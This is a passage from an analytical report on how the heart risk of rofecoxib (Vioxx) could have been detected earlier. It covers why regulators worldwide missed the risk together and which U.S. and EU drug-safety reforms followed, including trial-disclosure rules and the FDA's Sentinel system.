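Joseph Ross of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues avoided the naproxen problem by using only trials with a placebo group. According to Medical Xpress (2009), they wanted to know whether and when the published and unpublished trials together could have revealed the risk. They had individual patients' data from Merck's files, so they could count the same outcome in every trial. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that six of the trials were unpublished and became known only through the lawsuits. Before APPROVe, the unpublished data covered 36 percent of the patients in placebo-controlled trials.

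Ross's team counted every death, whatever the cause, and every clot that the trial doctors had reported. By September 2004, the pooled data covered 30 trials and 20,152 patients.

| Data available by | Relative risk against placebo (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) | 0.02 |
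| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) | below 0.001 |

Ross and colleagues dated the signal to June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. That date relies on a lenient statistical standard, because the P value of 0.05 would not remain significant after correction for repeated testing. The April 2002 result would also fall just short. But the evidence needed to justify another safety trial can be weaker than the evidence needed to prove that a drug works. By mid-2001 the best estimate was a 35 percent increase in risk over placebo, and the confidence interval was by then barely compatible with no added risk.

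Merck told MDedge that the analysis by Ross's team "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". All of its authors were, or had been, consultants for people suing Merck, which is a reason to check their choices. The most important choice was which outcome to measure. Merck's chief executive had told the Senate that pooled trials showed no difference between Vioxx and placebo in confirmed heart events. Ross's team included clots that no outside panel had confirmed and deaths with no obvious link to the heart, so the two findings could both be true. The excess deaths in the Alzheimer's trials probably explain much of the difference between them.

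Counting every death adds noise, because the total includes deaths from cancers and infections. But a death is hard to misclassify, and the doctors who reported the events did not know which patients were taking Vioxx. In a blinded trial, careless diagnosis usually makes a difference between the groups harder to detect and rarely creates one. A company that wants to show its drug is safe should be able to explain why more patients died on it.

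### Replaying the patient records

Researchers have also used old medical records to test whether routine monitoring could have caught the problem. In March 2026, Moslemzadeh and colleagues published one such test, based on British family doctors' records. They found 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or episode of heart failure between 1999 and 2004, and ran their analysis on one year of data, then two, and so on up to five.

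One of the two methods compared these patients with 10,745 other people who had taken rofecoxib at some time, matched for age, sex, doctor's practice and date. Current users had 1.18 times the risk of people who had stopped more than six months earlier (1.08 to 1.29). The result first became statistically significant in May 2002, with three years of data, when current users had 1.46 times the risk (1.18 to 1.81).

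The other method, called case-crossover, compares patients with themselves. If a woman had a heart attack in March 2001, the analyst checks whether she was on rofecoxib in the three months before it, then checks earlier three-month periods when she was well. Her sex, genes and lifelong habits do not distort the comparison because they are the same in every period. Patients were on rofecoxib in 42 percent of the periods just before an event and 29 percent of the earlier ones, and the estimated risk was 1.83 times as high on the drug as off it (1.53 to 2.18). This method gave a significant result after two years, in May 2001.

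The two-year estimate, though, was 3.94 (1.88 to 8.25), more than twice the final figure. That is what one would expect if the drug's growing popularity had distorted the result. When doctors are prescribing a new drug more each month, any patient is more likely to be on it now than a year ago, whether or not it does harm. Suppose that use rises from 20 to 30 percent of patients between the earlier and later periods for reasons unrelated to the heart:

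false odds ratio: (0.30 ÷ 0.70) ÷ (0.20 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 1.7

A harmless drug would then appear to raise the risk by 70 percent. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that rising use inflates their estimate, and the problem is worst in a drug's first years, when an early warning is most valuable. They also cite a Danish study that used a related method, the case-time-control design, which corrects for trends in use by measuring them in people who did not fall ill. This method detected the link with heart attacks after a year and a half, while a conventional comparison in the same records took three and a half years.

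The British study found no effect of dose, with ratios of 1.19 below 25 mg a day and 1.17 at 25 mg or more. This is consistent with the steep rise at high doses in Graham's study, because the British high-dose group included everyone on the ordinary 25 mg tablet. Risk was clearly higher only after more than three months of continuous use.

Patadia and colleagues found no signal in the World Health Organization's database of spontaneous reports until late 2004. They also searched seven databases of European health records, covering 30 million people in four countries. In those records, rofecoxib crossed the threshold for a signal in 2000. In the third quarter of that year, people taking it had 4.5 times the heart attack risk of people who were not (2.84 to 6.72). The ratio then fell for two years and settled at about 2.

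A ratio of 4.5 is too high to be the drug's effect alone. The databases recorded 49 heart attacks among rofecoxib users in 2000, over about 5,560 person-years:

49 ÷ 5,560 ≈ 8.8 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years

Graham assumed a rate of 7.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 for American painkiller users who were not taking rofecoxib. Rates differ between countries, but the early European signal may mostly reflect how old and ill the first users were. Patadia and colleagues acknowledge that the method did not correct for illness.

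Their comparison also makes spontaneous reporting look slower than it was. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the FDA's database held 26 American reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib by October 2000, three years before the first report in Patadia's search. That search probably missed them because its terms were narrow. But the FDA also had 37 such reports for celecoxib, so these counts were no reason to single out rofecoxib.

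A cruder approach gives an even earlier date. *The Tell-Tale Heart* tracked hospital stays for heart attacks across a whole population and found a sharp rise within eight months of Vioxx's launch, reaching 18.5 percent while the drug was on the market. Stays for appendicitis, pneumonia and aortic aneurysm did not follow the same pattern. But the rise is implausibly large for Vioxx alone to explain. A drug that doubles the risk could add 18.5 percent to all heart attacks only if its users had accounted for 18.5 percent of them before taking it. By the figures behind Graham's estimate, only about 1.4 million Americans were on Vioxx at any one time. Celecoxib could have added to the effect, but something else, such as a change in how hospitals diagnosed heart attacks, must have contributed.

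### The limits of hindsight

| Method | Date of alarm | Main source of false alarms | Were the data available to regulators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of arthritis and back pain trials | End of 2000 | Naproxen as the main comparison drug | Largely, through the FDA's files |
| Running total of placebo trials | June 2001, borderline | Repeated testing; unrelated deaths | Merck held them all; the FDA had part |
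| British records, patients compared with themselves | May 2001 | Rising prescriptions | The records existed |
| British records, current against past users | May 2002 | Differences between people who stop and people who continue | The records existed |
| European records | Late 2000, or 2001 allowing for delays | No correction for illness | The records existed, but not the network |
| WHO spontaneous reports | Late 2004 | Publicity | Yes |

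Technology was not the main obstacle. The British database goes back to 1987, researchers were already using it to study naproxen, and the case-crossover method dates from 1991. A spreadsheet is enough to keep a running total of trial results. The FDA held most of the results that Jüni and colleagues used, and from February 2001 regulators elsewhere could read much of the crucial material on its website. Using the European records, however, would have required first building the network, which was created only in 2008, and recent data would have arrived six to twelve months late.

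The risk would have been harder for regulators to detect from the placebo trials. In July 2001 Merck sent the FDA a count of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials that showed a smaller excess than Merck's internal analysis. The FDA could have asked for every patient's data from every placebo trial and pooled them itself, but it would have had to know what to ask for. Other regulators knew even less about what data Merck had.

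All these reconstructions share a weakness, which is that the researchers already knew the answer. They chose rofecoxib because it had turned out to be dangerous, and looked for heart attacks because those were the danger. A regulator in 2000 had to watch many drugs for many possible harms. Suppose it monitored 100 new drugs for 20 illnesses each. At the usual threshold, chance alone would make about 2.5 percent of harmless combinations look dangerous:

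100 × 20 × 0.025 = 50 false alarms

That figure is for a single round of testing and excludes false alarms caused by rising prescriptions or sicker patients. Neither the British nor the European replay tested harmless drugs alongside rofecoxib, so neither measured how often its method would have flagged a harmless drug.

This objection is weaker for rofecoxib than for most drugs. VIGOR, a randomised trial, had already linked one drug to one illness, and there was a biological reason to expect the harm. From 2000 onwards, regulators were testing a specific suspicion and needed only a comparison that did not involve naproxen. By mid-2001 the placebo trials could have supplied one, and British health records could have added weaker support within another year.

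An earlier finding of a 35 percent increase in risk, with a confidence interval that began at 1.00, would have justified a prominent warning and a trial of heart risk. It would not necessarily have forced a withdrawal, since in 2005 a narrow majority of the FDA's advisers and nearly all of Canada's favored allowing the drug on the market even though they knew the results of APPROVe.

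## Why separate reviews did not work as independent checks

More than 80 countries approved rofecoxib, and several regulators looked at its heart risk again after VIGOR. If those reviews had been independent, it would have taken extraordinary bad luck for all of them to fail. Suppose, purely for illustration, that five regulators examine a dangerous drug and each has a 20 percent chance of missing the danger. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five miss it is:

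0.20^5 = 0.00032, or 0.032 percent

That is about one dangerous drug in 3,000. Now suppose that 15 of the 20 percentage points come from a flaw in evidence that all five rely on, such as trials too small to show the harm. Each regulator is as fallible as before, but when the flaw is present they all fail together:

0.15 + 0.85 × (0.05 ÷ 0.85)^5 ≈ 0.15, or 15 percent

| Regulators | Chance that all miss the danger, unrelated mistakes | Chance that all miss it, shared flaw |
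|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.02% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 15.00% |

When regulators rely on the same flawed evidence, a second regulator still catches most of the mistakes that only the first one made. A third adds very little, and an eightieth would add nothing measurable. Halving the flaw in the evidence would cut the risk to about 7.5 percent, which is lower than any number of extra regulators could bring it.

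Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The NRC, America's nuclear regulator, counts such failures as a significant reason why safety systems in power plants are unavailable, because they can defeat built-in backups. The calculation above follows the simplest engineering model of the problem. *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the software company PTC, explains that the model assumes every component in the group fails when the shared cause occurs. That assumption is too strict for human reviewers, who can notice that a trial is too small, as the FDA's reviewers did in 1999.

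Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, reach a similar result for juries and expert panels. A classical theorem holds that if jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. *Jury theorems* rejects that conclusion for almost all real applications. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury with shared evidence grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is 85 percent in the example above. They also prove that if the standard of proof is high enough, even an unlimited jury cannot reach some verdicts. VIGOR put regulators in much the same position, because however many people reviewed that trial, they could not have used it alone to tell whether rofecoxib was harmful or naproxen was protective.

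A regulator that refuses a drug protects only its own country, whereas one working backup pump can save a whole reactor. If the five countries in the example have equal populations, a fifth of their combined population is exposed to the drug on average, whether or not the regulators' mistakes are related. Independent reviews reduce that average only if a warning in one country leads the other regulators to re-examine the drug.

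Thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, is the classic argument for having several regulators. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held back approval until she had better safety data, and that the United States largely escaped the disaster. But her caution did not stop sales abroad. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug only in November 1961, after a German doctor had linked it to birth defects, and Spain acted even later.

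### Six candidates for the shared flaw

The table ranks six things that could have made the reviews of rofecoxib fail together. Timing affects the ranking because Vioxx was on sale in the United States for 64 months, and the FDA had Merck's report on VIGOR for the last 51 of them. A cause that mattered only before VIGOR therefore explains a small part of the harm.

| Shared cause, most important first | Who shared it | What it leaves unexplained |
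|---|---|---|
| No trial built to measure heart risk | All the regulators, throughout | Why nobody insisted on one |
| Doubt counted in favour of a drug already on sale | All of them, under different laws | Why heart patients could still take it |
| The same trials | All of them, though the FDA saw more data than most | Inaction after VIGOR |
| Merck's naproxen explanation | Britain above all | Why sceptics gave much the same advice |
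| Weak powers after approval | Mainly the United States | Europe's decision |
| Reliance on other agencies | EU countries, by design | The FDA's decisions |

### The trial that nobody ran

In 1999 a careful regulator could see that the heart data were limited but could not produce more. The EU's scientific committee acknowledged in 2003, in *List of the Names, Pharmaceutical Forms, Strengths of the Medicinal Products*, that there were also not enough data to show a long-term advantage over ordinary NSAIDs when Europe first licensed COX-2 inhibitors.

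Other companies' data had the same weakness. At a public meeting in 2007, the FDA's Sharon Hertz recalled that the original celecoxib application had covered about 9,600 patients, nearly twice as many as the one for rofecoxib, and had shown no heart signal either. The transcript, FDA's *Arthritis Advisory Committee (AAC) Meeting* (2007), also records that after the withdrawal the agency asked the makers of older NSAIDs to search their files. Even pooled, the studies were small and mostly too short, with very few events, and nobody had checked the diagnoses independently. Regulators had trouble testing Merck's claims about naproxen partly because they had never had good long-term heart data on the drug.

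Sharing one set of trials made matters worse. Merck's original trials had roughly an 18 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of heart attacks. Suppose that five regulators had each demanded a fresh set of the same size:

chance that at least one set shows the harm: 1 − 0.82^5 ≈ 63 percent

That is a large gain, but it would also have raised the chance of at least one false alarm about a harmless drug from 2.5 percent to about 12 percent.

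After VIGOR, regulators needed a trial that could show whether rofecoxib was causing heart problems. VIGOR was not designed to count heart attacks, though Merck had already appointed outside panels to judge suspected clots. Topol's complaint in *Failing the Public Health* that the design had not anticipated heart problems at all therefore goes a little too far. According to FDAnews' *Merck Responds to Approvable Letters for Arcoxia*, the first arthritis research programme with heart problems as a main outcome was MEDAL, which Merck began in 2002 for a different drug, etoricoxib.

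A heart trial of rofecoxib would have been feasible. Detecting a doubling four times in five takes about 24 heart attacks in the comparison group. Among the healthy patients in Merck's early trials, that meant some 6,000 patient-years in each group. The Tennessee Medicaid patients had 11.6 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, so a trial in people like them could have been much smaller:

24.5 ÷ 0.0116 ≈ 2,100 patient-years in each group

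VIGOR had about 2,700 patients in each group and took 14 months from first enrolment to finish. If a regulator had secured such a trial in early 2001, the results could plausibly have been available by 2003, even allowing time to plan it. An ethics committee might have hesitated to approve giving a suspect drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, but doctors were already prescribing it to such people.

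The missing trial ranks first because it left every regulator with the same ambiguity, however good its staff were. But from 2000 onwards the regulators knew what evidence was missing, so its continued absence was also a failure to decide.

### Who had to settle the doubt

Merck's explanation of the VIGOR results, that naproxen protected the heart, gave regulators a respectable reason to wait. But it was probably not the decisive cause of the delay, because regulators waited even when they did not believe it. Britain's committee treated naproxen's protective effect as established. According to the consumer drug bulletin Worst Pills, Best Pills, the FDA's medical officer did not, objecting that naproxen would have had to work about twice as well as aspirin. The FDA had this objection on file and still settled for a label much like Europe's.

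The standard of proof explains more of why the reviews did not work as independent checks. Regulators left rofecoxib on sale unless someone could show that its harms outweighed its benefits, so unresolved doubt about its safety favoured keeping it there. The same agency could treat doubt differently before a drug reached the market. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FDA rejects Merck's Arcoxia* reports that when the FDA turned down etoricoxib in 2007, it told Merck to supply more data in support of the balance between benefit and risk. Celecoxib, which was already on the market, stayed there with stronger warnings, although the FDA had concluded in 2005 that it could not rank the COX-2 inhibitors by heart risk.

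The comparison is imperfect because celecoxib already had patients who depended on it and the FDA had become more cautious since 2004. But a shared rule about doubt can lead regulators to miss the same risk, just as a shared flaw in the evidence can. If each regulator requires proof of harm before withdrawing a drug, and none has that proof, they will all leave it on sale even if they disagree about naproxen.

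One explanation from within the FDA is that its legal powers were too weak, but its officials disagreed about whether it needed more. In March 2005, the FDA's Sandra Kweder asked a Senate committee for the power to order label changes and new trials. "The lapse from my perspective was the delay," she said, according to CBS News' *FDA Seeks Specific Vioxx Power*. The New York Times' *F.D.A. Official Admits 'Lapses' on Vioxx* (2005) reports that, when asked whether Merck had rejected the FDA's first proposals, she said each side had rejected many of the other's. Two days later, Janet Woodcock, also of the FDA, told the same committee that the agency needed no new authority, according to California Healthline's *Top FDA Official Testifies That Agency Requires No New Authority*. Psychiatric News' *FDA Officials Divided Over Need for Policy Change* called the two statements contradictory.

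Kweder's account fits the 22-month wait for the American label but not events in Europe, where France had expressly asked the committee whether to suspend or withdraw the licences. The FDA could also have asked Merck to withdraw Vioxx, though it never did. Merck could have refused, but Pfizer took another COX-2 inhibitor, valdecoxib (Bextra), off the American market in 2005 because the FDA asked it to.

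Reliance on other agencies is the hardest cause to measure. In Europe it was part of the system. The list of rofecoxib licences attached to the 2003 review runs to 34 pages and includes more than a dozen brand names, from Axxelor in Britain to Recox in Spain, but all the licences were based on one full assessment and then one committee's review. Outside Europe there is little direct evidence that one regulator kept the drug because another had. Regulators in Canada and Australia may have found the FDA's caution reassuring, or they may have read the same trial and reached the same conclusion.

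### Was it a reasonable judgement?

A more sympathetic view is that regulators made a defensible choice between an uncertain harm and a proven benefit. VIGOR had shown convincingly that rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach complications than naproxen, and such complications can kill. On average, patients in the trial had slightly more extra clots than avoided complications, but patients differ. Suppose that a serious clot and a serious stomach complication are equally bad, and that a patient's heart risk is average for the trial. Rofecoxib cut complicated stomach events by 57 percent, so the two effects balance when the patient's stomach risk on naproxen is:

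0.97 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 1.7 complicated events per 100 patient-years

The average stomach risk on naproxen was 1.37. For a patient whose risk was a quarter higher than that, rofecoxib's benefits and harms would balance, and someone with a healthy heart and a history of bleeding ulcers could well benefit overall. Even in 2005, after the APPROVe results, a narrow majority of the FDA's advisers thought that some patients should be able to choose rofecoxib. It was therefore not obviously wrong for a regulator to keep the drug available in 2001.

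At the 2007 meeting, however, Bob Rappaport, who ran the FDA division responsible for these drugs, said the agency had concluded in 2005 that the overall reduction in serious bleeding from COX-2 inhibitors remained uncertain. The agency also did not know whether these drugs protected the stomach better than an older NSAID taken with an acid-suppressing pill. If that combination worked as well, patients could have had the same protection without the heart risk.

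The argument also supports a narrower licence than any of these regulators chose. If the drug mainly helped people with vulnerable stomachs and mainly harmed people with vulnerable hearts, regulators could have restricted it to the first group and kept it from the second. Europe already used this kind of restriction, since the label attached to its 2003 review barred patients with severe heart failure.

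Uncertainty about a drug's harm is a good reason not to ban it at once, but also a good reason to require a trial, especially when millions of people take the drug. The sympathetic view therefore justifies leaving rofecoxib on sale much better than it justifies letting four years pass without requiring a trial of its heart risk.

### When regulators did disagree

Regulators can disagree about a drug, as they did over etoricoxib (Arcoxia), Merck's next COX-2 inhibitor. It received its first approval in 2002, and by April 2007 it was on the market in 63 countries. Merck also wanted to sell it in the United States for osteoarthritis, but the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 1 against it, and the agency refused approval two weeks later.

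Merck had much better heart data this time. More than 34,000 patients had enrolled in MEDAL, and half of them took etoricoxib for an average of 18 months. The rate of serious clots was 1.24 per 100 patient-years on etoricoxib and 1.30 on diclofenac, an older NSAID. But Merck had again compared its drug with another painkiller rather than a placebo. In *Testimony Concerning Etoricoxib (Arcoxia)*, Wolfe argued on behalf of the consumer group Public Citizen that the choice of diclofenac favored etoricoxib, because diclofenac also blocks COX-2 fairly selectively and carries its own heart risk. Compared with naproxen, he said, etoricoxib looked about as bad as rofecoxib had. If diclofenac may cause heart attacks too, the similar clot rates in MEDAL don't settle whether etoricoxib does.

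The advisers thought that the risk of heart attack and stroke outweighed a marginal advantage in minor stomach problems. They noted that Merck had not estimated how many patients needed another option. Robert Meyer, a senior FDA official, said the heart concern might extend to nearly all NSAIDs, "with the possible exception of naproxen", according to FDAnews' *FDA Advisory Committee Rejects Merck's Arcoxia*. Two of the 21 voters had declared financial ties to Merck, and at least one of them voted against its drug.

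Europe reached the opposite decision. Merck had applied there to extend etoricoxib's use to ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, at 90 mg a day. National regulators disagreed about the heart risk of that dose, and France forced a review by the EU's scientific committee. In June 2008 the committee found that the benefits outweighed the risks (European Medicines Agency, *Opinion Following an Article 31(2) Referral*, 2008). It judged the clotting risk similar to diclofenac's and saw some advantage for the upper digestive tract. As conditions, patients whose blood pressure stayed above 140/90 without adequate control were not to take the drug, and Merck had to study whether 60 mg would be enough (European Medicines Agency, *Questions and Answers on the Review of Etoricoxib-Containing Medicines*, 2008).

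The FDA was considering etoricoxib at doses of 30 and 60 mg for osteoarthritis, while the European committee was considering a higher dose for inflammatory diseases. But the drug was already licensed across the EU at the doses the FDA had refused. Both agencies knew that its clotting risk resembled diclofenac's, but they disagreed over whether being no worse than diclofenac was good enough for a new drug.

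The FDA's refusal to approve etoricoxib proves that the drug's approval in 63 other countries did not bind the agency. It is weaker evidence that the FDA would have been as independent before Vioxx was withdrawn. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FDA panel turns down Merck pill* (2007) described the panel's vote as a sign of hardened attitudes towards drug safety. It also quoted David Graham, who had warned about Vioxx, predicting "a potential public-health disaster" if the FDA approved the drug. The disagreement between regulators does not settle whether patients in 63 countries were taking a drug they would have been better off without or some Americans were going without a useful treatment.

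Lumiracoxib, a COX-2 inhibitor from Novartis, is a better example of several regulators serving as independent checks. The danger was liver failure, not heart attacks.

| Date | Decision on lumiracoxib |
|---|---|
| November 2006 | EU countries approve it through mutual recognition |
| August 2007 | Australia cancels its registration; New Zealand follows |
| September 2007 | The United States refuses approval and asks for more safety data |
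| October 2007 | Canada asks Novartis to stop sales |
| November 2007 | Britain and Germany suspend sales |
| December 2007 | The European Medicines Agency recommends withdrawal throughout the EU |
| 2008 | The Philippines, Brazil and Colombia order it off the market |

Australia acted on eight reports of serious liver damage in Australian patients, including two deaths and two liver transplants, rather than on a new reading of the company's trials. Within about four months, its alarm had led regulators across much of the world to act. The warning spread because regulators paid attention to one another, which might also have spread false reassurance about rofecoxib.

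The liver damage from lumiracoxib was also much easier to recognise than extra heart attacks, because sudden liver failure is rare. The case therefore suggests that separate national reporting systems work well for rare and striking harms, but it provides little evidence about whether they can detect a rise in a common illness.

### What Japan adds

Japan should not count as the one independent check that worked, because rofecoxib stayed off its market through delay rather than caution. If Merck's partner Banyu had begun its study three years earlier, Japan might well have approved the drug on evidence no better than other regulators had.

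A country that asks for its own trials, such as Japan, usually gets a drug later and can learn from patients elsewhere in the meantime. The delay protects people even from harms that no reviewer suspects. But it also keeps useful medicines from patients for longer, and it works only because other countries go first.

### Which form of redundancy failed

The Vioxx case shows that having more agencies read the sponsor's file does not always add protection. After the first few competent reviews, the remaining danger lay in the trials themselves and in the common habit of leaving a drug on sale while its risks were in doubt. Approval by an eightieth country gave patients almost no new information.

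A second review was still useful, because the FDA's heart specialists exposed the weakness of the naproxen explanation. But the FDA had no rule that required a restriction or a trial after such a finding. Adding more reviewers who had the same doubts and were equally free to do nothing would not have created that rule.

The argument for redundancy in evidence still holds after this case. An overseer with its own trial or health records can find something missing from the company's file. Engineers take a similar view of their systems. Idaho National Laboratory, which studies digital controls for nuclear plants, calls diversity the primary means of reducing common-cause failures, but warns that it makes systems more complex and may not cover every source of error. With drugs, the drawbacks are more trials, more false alarms and later access to treatments that work. These are hard to justify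 for every harm a drug might cause, but much easier to justify when a large trial has already pointed to one.

Separate regulators can also check one another's judgement, provided that a regulator that disagrees can act on its view. France twice forced Europe to reconsider COX-2 inhibitors, and each time a single committee then decided for all member states. This avoided conflicting rules, but it also meant that a national regulator with doubts could not try a stricter policy in its own country while its neighbours kept the drug. With lumiracoxib, Australia acted first, and other regulators had to explain why they should not follow. No regulator took that first step with rofecoxib before Merck withdrew it.

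## What governments changed afterwards

After Merck withdrew Vioxx, the United States and the European Union gave regulators more power over drugs already on sale and made companies disclose more about their trials. Regulators had reviewed Vioxx separately but missed the same heart risk, largely because they all relied on Merck's evidence. Reforms would therefore help most if they gave regulators evidence, or analysis of evidence, that the drug's maker does not control. Most of the reforms do this only in part, because companies still design and pay for most trials.

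### The 2006 inquiry

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health, to examine how the country monitored approved drugs. A committee finished the report in 2006, and it appeared in print as *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007). The committee found that the FDA was short of money and lacked clear authority to make companies comply, so it had to negotiate with them. Like David Graham, the committee objected that the office monitoring drugs after approval could not act on what it found. It wanted that office to share authority with the one that approved drugs, and Congress to let the FDA make a drug's continued sale conditional on label changes, new trials or a pause in advertising to consumers.

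Those powers would still leave the sponsor producing the evidence, but the committee also wanted the FDA to run more studies of large health databases. It proposed that government agencies, insurers and drug companies form a partnership to plan and fund important safety trials, with Congress paying the public share. Such a partnership could have run the heart trial of rofecoxib that was never done, though drug companies would have had a say in it.

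The committee also wanted taxes, rather than company fees, to pay for the new safety work. Fees already supplied more than half of the FDA drug centre's budget and came with targets that favoured fast approval. The committee thought a separate safety centre might become necessary if the reforms fell short, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*.

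### The power to order a trial

Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act in September 2007. It lets the FDA order a company to investigate a signal of serious risk, even years after approval. The heart attacks in the VIGOR trial would have been such a signal. The FDA must first decide whether side-effect reports and its own analysis of health records could answer the question. If not, it can order the company to do a study, but it can demand a clinical trial only if a less demanding study would not be enough.

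The law also set deadlines for negotiating label changes and let the FDA impose a change if the company did not agree, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. The Vioxx label change had taken 22 months.

The FDA has often used its power to order studies. Choi, Etchey and colleagues (2024), in *A descriptive analysis of postmarketing requirement studies and clinical trials*, counted 1,079 orders under the law between 2013 and 2019, about a quarter of them issued after the drug had gone on sale. Companies had fulfilled 339, and 180 of those led to label changes. Among completed clinical trials, the median time from order to results was 690 days. If the FDA had ordered a heart trial of rofecoxib when its advisers met in February 2001, results at that pace would have arrived at the end of 2002, 21 months before the withdrawal. This estimate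 is somewhat optimistic, because the median excludes trials that were still running and a heart trial needs many patients.

Many studies run late. By fiscal year 2024, companies had completed 35 percent of the 316 studies that the FDA required in 2018, and another 24 percent were delayed, according to *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026). Of all open requirements, 70 percent were on schedule, but a study counts as on schedule if the company has not missed a date in the original timetable, so it may still be years from an answer. In an earlier dispute, which RAPS reported, the FDA put the share on schedule at 88 percent in 2015. If the agency counted the same way both times, companies have become less punctual.

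It is unclear whether the law has made the FDA act sooner. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues followed 560 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. For each drug, they recorded when the FDA first issued a safety announcement or a new boxed warning, or when the drug left the market for safety reasons.

After adjustment, the time to that first action was 0.40 times as long for drugs approved after the law took effect as for earlier drugs (confidence interval 0.15 to 1.07). The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval is compatible with a large improvement. Among the 91 drugs that had a safety action within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 to 1.8 years. The study could not show that the law caused the shorter wait, and it did not count ordinary label changes, which the law was partly meant to speed up.

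Even when the FDA orders a trial, the company runs it and sees the data first. The agency can press for the trial to address the right question and use a suitable comparison group, which would have helped greatly after VIGOR, but it still depends on the company to report the results fully.

### Trials on the public record

Some of Merck's placebo trials became public only through the lawsuits, so outsiders had not known to ask for the results. The 2007 law requires sponsors to register most trials beyond the earliest phase on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to post summary results, normally within a year of completion.

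FDA (2026) found that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the rule had no results on the site. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, think that missed deadlines and staff turnover are more common causes. They also count only 232 preliminary notices of noncompliance since 2013 and 8 formal ones since 2021. Vioxx earned Merck $2.5 billion a year, whereas the initial fine for all the violations in one proceeding is at most $10,000, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. An offender can also lose federal grants.

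Sponsors also write the summaries. If a sponsor counts deaths under two sets of rules, as Merck did in the Alzheimer's trials, the results page might show only the more favourable count.

In October 2016 the European Medicines Agency began to publish the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply for a licence, starting with more than 100, according to Pink Sheet's *It's Started*. These reports let outside researchers check a company's account against its detailed results. The agency suspended the programme in 2018 but later made an exception for Covid-19 medicines, Pink Sheet reports. The programme resumed for drugs with new active ingredients that received a committee opinion from September 2023 onwards, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication*. Since April 2025 it has also covered major new uses of existing drugs (Kirkegaard, 2025). It does not cover generic drugs, according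 to Quigley (2024), in *Clinical data publication*.

The policy would not have covered rofecoxib. It applies to drugs that go through the EU's central procedure, as LexBlog notes, whereas rofecoxib got its European licences through mutual recognition. The published reports also contain the company's own analyses, but not the individual patient data that Ross's team had.

The FDA has started to publish its letters refusing to approve drugs, according to the consumer group CSPI (2026), which wants the agency to do the same for medical devices. The letters contain no new data, but they give other regulators a critical assessment written by the FDA rather than the drug's sponsor.

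### How Sentinel works

The 2007 law also required the FDA to build a system that searches health records for harm instead of waiting for doctors to report it. That system, Sentinel, comes closest to giving the agency evidence that the drug's manufacturer does not control. Insurers keep their own records of diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays, but convert them to a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre sends each insurer the same program to run on its records. The insurers return only summary results, which the centre combines into a report for the FDA.

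By April 2024, Sentinel covered 128.7 million people with current insurance, according to *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025), which the Sentinel Operations Center, the contractor that runs the system, wrote with the FDA. A smaller network links insurance claims to medical records from hospitals and clinics for more than 25 million people. Those records can include doctors' notes and other details missing from claims.

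With so many patients, chance would soon have stopped being an excuse in the Vioxx case. About 1.4 million Americans, or 0.5 percent of the population, were taking the drug at any one time. The same share of Sentinel's current members would be about 640,000 people. Using the lower of Graham's rates for painkiller users who were not on Vioxx, one would expect:

640,000 × 0.0079 ÷ 12 ≈ 420 heart attacks a month if the drug were harmless

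If Vioxx raised the risk by 35 percent, there would be about 570 cases in a month. Comparing Vioxx users with an equally large group of similar people, using only that month's data, would give a confidence interval for the relative risk of about 1.2 to 1.5, though real records arrive with a delay.

Sentinel's comparison is reliable only if the two groups of patients are similar. If Vioxx users had been 35 percent more likely to have a heart attack even without the drug, the system would show the same difference, and adding more patients would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Sentinel could have given the FDA a strong reason to demand a trial in 2001, but the trial would still have been necessary.

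When the FDA judges Sentinel good enough to answer a question, it runs the study itself instead of ordering the company to. By the end of 2024 it had made that judgement about 26 serious risks, involving 11 drugs, and had completed its work on 16 of those risks. From 2022 to 2024, Sentinel studies contributed to one withdrawal and four label changes, and in 17 other studies the FDA concluded that it didn't need to act. One of the label changes warned that beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, can cause dangerously low blood sugar in children. The FDA had noticed a single published case, then used Sentinel and other sources to investigate.

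FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of talks with drug companies, counts 784 completed analyses since 2016, with 12 label changes and one withdrawal. These figures do not by themselves show a low success rate, because one study can need several analyses and ruling out a suspected harm is also useful. But health records can be falsely reassuring, as in the 2003 study of Ontario records that found no increase in heart risk on Vioxx.

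The FDA often decides that Sentinel cannot answer a safety question. Between 2022 and 2024, it decided this for 134 safety concerns, 125 of which had come up before the drug was approved. The usual reasons are that insurance claims lack clinical detail and the available methods have gaps, according to the FDA minutes of a second meeting. The law then allows the agency to order the drug's sponsor to do a study, so the evidence again comes from the company.

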